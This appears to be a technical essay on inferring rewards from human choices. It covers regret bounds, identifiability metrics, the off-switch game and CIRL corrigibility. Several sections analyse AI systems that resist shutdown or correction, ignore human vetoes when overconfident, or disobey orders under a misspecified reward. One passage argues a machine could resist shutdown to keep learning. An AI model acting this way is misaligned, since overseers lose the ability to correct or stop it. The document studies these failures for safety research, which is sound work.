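"Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret" is the subtitle of a 2024 paper on this problem by Fluri and colleagues. For example, suppose a learned reward rates every route in a city correctly except a slow ferry, which it rates above everything else. If the ferry appears in 1% of the test comparisons, the reward is at least 99% accurate on the test, but an assistant that picks the highest-rated route will choose the ferry whenever it is available.

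Low error does limit regret when the data cover every option. Let ε be the average absolute error of the learned reward over the data, and let q be the probability of the rarest option. The assistant's regret depends on its errors about only two options, the best one and the one it chose. Each has a probability of at least q, so

regret ≤ ε / q

With ε = 0.001 and q = 0.01, regret is at most 0.1. If the rarest option has a probability of one in a million, the same error allows a regret of 1,000, and the guarantee is useless. A language model can produce so many texts that most of them are far less likely than one in a million. Optimisation makes this worse because it can make rare texts common.

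Retraining finds such errors only if the optimiser reaches them and someone can recognise the result as bad. It also can't distinguish between rewards that agree in the training environment. The analyst could also test the width of the posterior by training a separate policy on each of several rewards drawn from it, though this takes more computation. If the policies behave differently, the data have left something important undetermined, but policies that behave alike may still all be wrong in the same way.

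### Metrics with assumptions of their own

Metrics for identifiability can fail too. In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues tested several metrics that researchers use to judge whether a neural network's internal features match the true factors behind its data. They built artificial encoders with known properties instead of training any, so every wrong score was due to the metric.

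The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each true factor with a different learned feature and averages the correlations. Random features should score close to 0, but pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many features as samples, because matching picks the largest chance correlations. When the true factors were strongly correlated, the score approached 1 even for an encoder that mixed all of them. The score also stayed at 1 when the encoder kept only one of ten factors, because the metric counts only matched pairs.

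These experiments concern features rather than rewards, and real encoders may behave differently, but each failure has a close parallel in reward inference. Random features can score well, just as coin-flip answers can narrow a posterior. A metric that ignores missing factors resembles a posterior with no weight for scenery. The warning about sample size also applies directly to language models. Joshi and colleagues calculate that evaluating a model with 4,096 internal features on a few hundred samples is well within the range where MCC is unreliable.

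They advise reporting a random encoder's score next to the real encoder's. For reward inference, the equivalent is to publish the log-determinant and accuracy for shuffled labels alongside the real results, which would require one extra run.

The tests compare as follows:

| Test | Flat direction | Faulty calculation | Wrong model that leaves a misfit | Bias that mimics a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
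| Eigenvalues of the information matrix | Yes, near the fitted reward | No | No | No |
| Refitting under different priors | Yes, if the priors differ in that direction | No | No | No |
| Data cloning or growth rate | Yes, if the calculation keeps correlations | No | No | No |
| Shuffled labels | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Batch against rounds | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| Planted rewards, with shrinkage and error | Yes | Yes | No | No |
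| Posterior predictive checks | No | Sometimes | Yes, with the right statistic | No |
| Fitted β | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Sandwich or bagged posterior | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Prediction in a changed environment | Yes, if the change separates the rewards | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if the change alters the bias |
| Training a policy on the reward | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Only if someone can judge the result independently |

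## What a system does when it trusts a narrow posterior

Suppose an assistant is about to drive a person down the motorway. It can go without asking, or it can announce the plan and let the person veto it. If the person vetoes it, the assistant takes the lane instead. Let U be the motorway's reward minus the lane's. The person knows U, but the assistant has only a posterior over it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this decision for a robot with an off switch. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Being off is worth 0, as the lane is here. Waiting is worthwhile only if the human might know better, so the robot's reason to wait depends on how uncertain it is.

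### The gain from asking

A person who never errs allows the motorway exactly when U is positive, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. If the assistant doesn't ask, it can only go by the mean μ of its posterior. When μ is positive it takes the motorway, which is worth μ on average. The gain from asking is the difference, which equals the average harm that a veto would prevent:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − μ = E[max(−U, 0)]

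For a normal posterior with standard deviation s, we can write U = μ + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The motorway is the worse road when Z is below −μ/s, and integrating −U over that region gives

gain = s φ(μ/s) − μ Φ(−μ/s)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that Z is below x. With a mean of 1, the gain falls very quickly as the posterior narrows:

| Standard deviation of U | Probability that the motorway is worse | Gain from asking |
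|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 24% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 3 in 10 million | about 10⁻⁸ |

Asking a question always takes some time and attention. If that lowers utility by 0.01, the assistant should ask when the standard deviation is 1 and go ahead without asking when it is 0.2. If U is really −1, going ahead loses 1. Asking would have lost only 0.01, because the person was there, knew the answer and would have vetoed the action.

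A faulty calculation can easily narrow a posterior this much. Suppose the prior means are 0.5 for the weight on speed and −0.5 for the weight on quiet, and the person makes the usual 200 near-even choices between the bypass and the old road. Those choices carry no information about U, so its exact posterior still has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Mean-field inference gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.20, so 200 choices between two other roads lead the assistant to stop asking about the motorway.

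### When the person can make mistakes

If the person sometimes vetoes good plans, asking can do harm even when it is free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. For a normal belief, they prove that

gain = s² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is its slope, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and when the person's decisions depend more on U. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they came at random.

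For a Boltzmann person, the gain is positive exactly when

s² > 2|μ| / β

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, asking is worthwhile if β is above 2, but reducing the standard deviation to 0.2 raises that threshold to 50. A person with β = 50 has less than a 1% chance of letting through an action worth −0.1, so the overconfident assistant ignores people who hardly ever make a mistake that matters. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when a boundedly rational human first communicates a preference, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

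Designers can't solve this by making every posterior very wide. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the robot's uncertainty, the robot was most valuable to the human when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

An overconfident system is also slow to learn from correction. The person who taps whatever is on the left made 1,000 choices that produced a posterior near 0.5, when U was really −0.5. Even if the assistant asks about the motorway and treats each veto as one more Bradley–Terry choice, it would take about 245 vetoes in a row to change the sign of its estimate.

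### Obedience with a wrong reward model

In the off-switch game, the robot's belief is given. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that forms its belief from the orders it receives. In each round, a person orders an action, and the robot updates its estimate of the reward and takes the action with the highest estimated reward. The paper defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra reward the robot earns compared with always obeying.

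If a robot's model is correct, it is a good sign when the robot obeys less often. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on the posterior mean never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. They also prove that the two behave identically only if the person never errs. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only optimal orders.

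When the robot's model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been. Its autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient, and it still eventually reached the maximum advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

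The route example shows why a missing feature makes a robot disobey. Suppose a third road is exactly halfway between the bypass and the old road in both speed and quiet, and the person orders the robot to take it for the scenery. Under any reward that is linear in speed and quiet, one of the other two roads scores at least as high, so the robot treats the order as a mistake. It will never follow the order except to break a tie, however often the person repeats it.

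Such orders can also reveal the problem. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey the first ten orders regardless of what it inferred. For each order, the robot checked whether a reward fitted to that order alone would have led it to obey. If the rate was well below 100%, the robot kept obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. The check relies on a property of maximum-likelihood estimates, which the simulated robots used instead of a full posterior. Assuming the wrong β also didn't change the actions of robots using these estimates, but it can change the actions of a robot that uses the posterior mean.

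*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that uncertainty about a parameter may not help at all if the reward function contains an error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a human and a machine share a reward that only the human knows. In one example, a machine chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine believes the risky plan is worth 2 + 52θ.

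The faulty machine then expects either 2 or 54 from the risky plan, both better than 1. It takes that plan whatever it believes about θ, and in 5% of cases the result is a loss of 50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, more than the other 95% can make up. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the machine treats the instruction as evidence about θ, and no value of θ would change its plan. Even if its posterior over θ is as wide as the prior, it has no reason to stop.

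The earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume a correct posterior. Hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown instruction restores a positive expected value of 0.9, but only if the machine can't avoid the state in which the human can give that instruction. Carey also describes an error that the ten-order check would miss. A machine that can't distinguish a better action from a worse one, and records both under the same name, can predict the human's choices perfectly and pass the check, then always take the worse action.

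Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to disable. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes deference a separate objective that ranks above the task reward. In a design like this, a narrowing posterior alone wouldn't remove the system's reason to defer.

### Fully updated deference

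Even when the posterior is correct, the system eventually loses its incentive to ask, because the gain from asking goes to zero as the standard deviation does. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to using uncertainty about values to keep machines under human control.

Suppose two candidate rewards remain, equally probable, and the machine can score up to 100 under either. A compromise between them would score 50. If the machine shuts down, people will pursue what they want and score 70. Shutting down therefore looks better than acting now, but the machine can score 100 if it avoids being shut down and studies people until it has identified the right reward. A machine that takes this option into account has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

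*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives a small example of this in an off-switch game with 100 rounds. The robot proposes an action worth −1, and the human tells it to switch off. In a single-round game the robot would comply, but with 99 rounds left it does better by staying on and proposing another action, worth 1. Allowing the human to answer "wait" solves the problem in this game, because an instruction to switch off then means that no action is worth proposing.

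According to Arbital, uncertainty that no observation can resolve would not keep a machine deferential, because the machine would average over it and act as if it had a single fixed reward. But a flat direction in the existing data can still give the machine a reason to ask, if the person's veto would be informative about it. The bypass choices leave U undetermined, but a veto of the motorway would reveal the sign of U, so an assistant with the exact posterior still gains 0.20 from asking.

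One reply to the objection is that a machine with a correct, fully updated posterior no longer needs to defer. If the assistant knows U, it takes the motorway exactly when the person would have allowed it, and a veto would never improve the result. *Human Control* (2023) proves the related result that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if it knows the human's values and what the human has observed, is able to shut down, and never receives an unnecessary shutdown request.

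The reply assumes that the true reward is in the hypothesis space and has positive prior probability. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates what happens otherwise with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The rewards it considers differ only in the paperclips' colour, so once it learns that the colour is red, it has no further reason to consult people.

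The same article reports an exchange between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell argues that a method for learning values is real progress, just as writing a square-root algorithm and proving it correct is progress over guessing the root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences could be much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he replies that if the rule learns the wrong thing, having learned its goal from people gives the machine no reason to accept shutdown.

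The two positions mainly disagree about whether anyone can write a prior that reliably leads to the right values. Arbital accepts that such a prior would solve most of the problem. Having the true reward in the hypothesis space isn't enough if the machine's model of the demonstrator is wrong. As in the left-side example, the posterior can then narrow onto a pseudo-true reward, and the machine loses its reason to defer just as it would if it had found the true reward.

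### Hedging instead of asking

When nobody is available to answer questions, a system can choose an action that does tolerably well under many rewards. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate their robust approach with a simulated agent, Alice, whose preference for one policy over another has a true strength of 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that are still possible put that strength anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Their method returns the midpoint, 0.20, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary reward from the set could give an error of up to 1.64.

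This kind of caution can lower the expected reward. With the exact posterior from the bypass choices, the 95% interval for U runs from −1.8 to 3.8. An assistant that guards against the worst value in that interval takes the lane, although it expects the motorway to be better by 1.

Hedging over the whole equivalence class can lead to even more regret. The bypass choices don't limit U, so the possible regret is unlimited unless the analyst assumes bounds. If each weight lies between −3 and 3 and the two sum to zero, U can be anything from −6 to 6. Taking each road half the time then gives the best guarantee, an average regret of at most 3. If the person is available after all and knows U, a single answer from them would reduce the regret to zero.

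These policies protect only against the rewards they take into account. The mean-field posterior gives a 95% interval for U from 0.6 to 1.4. The motorway is the better choice at every value in that interval, so the cautious assistant does what an incautious one would do and takes a person whose true U is −1 on the motorway every time.
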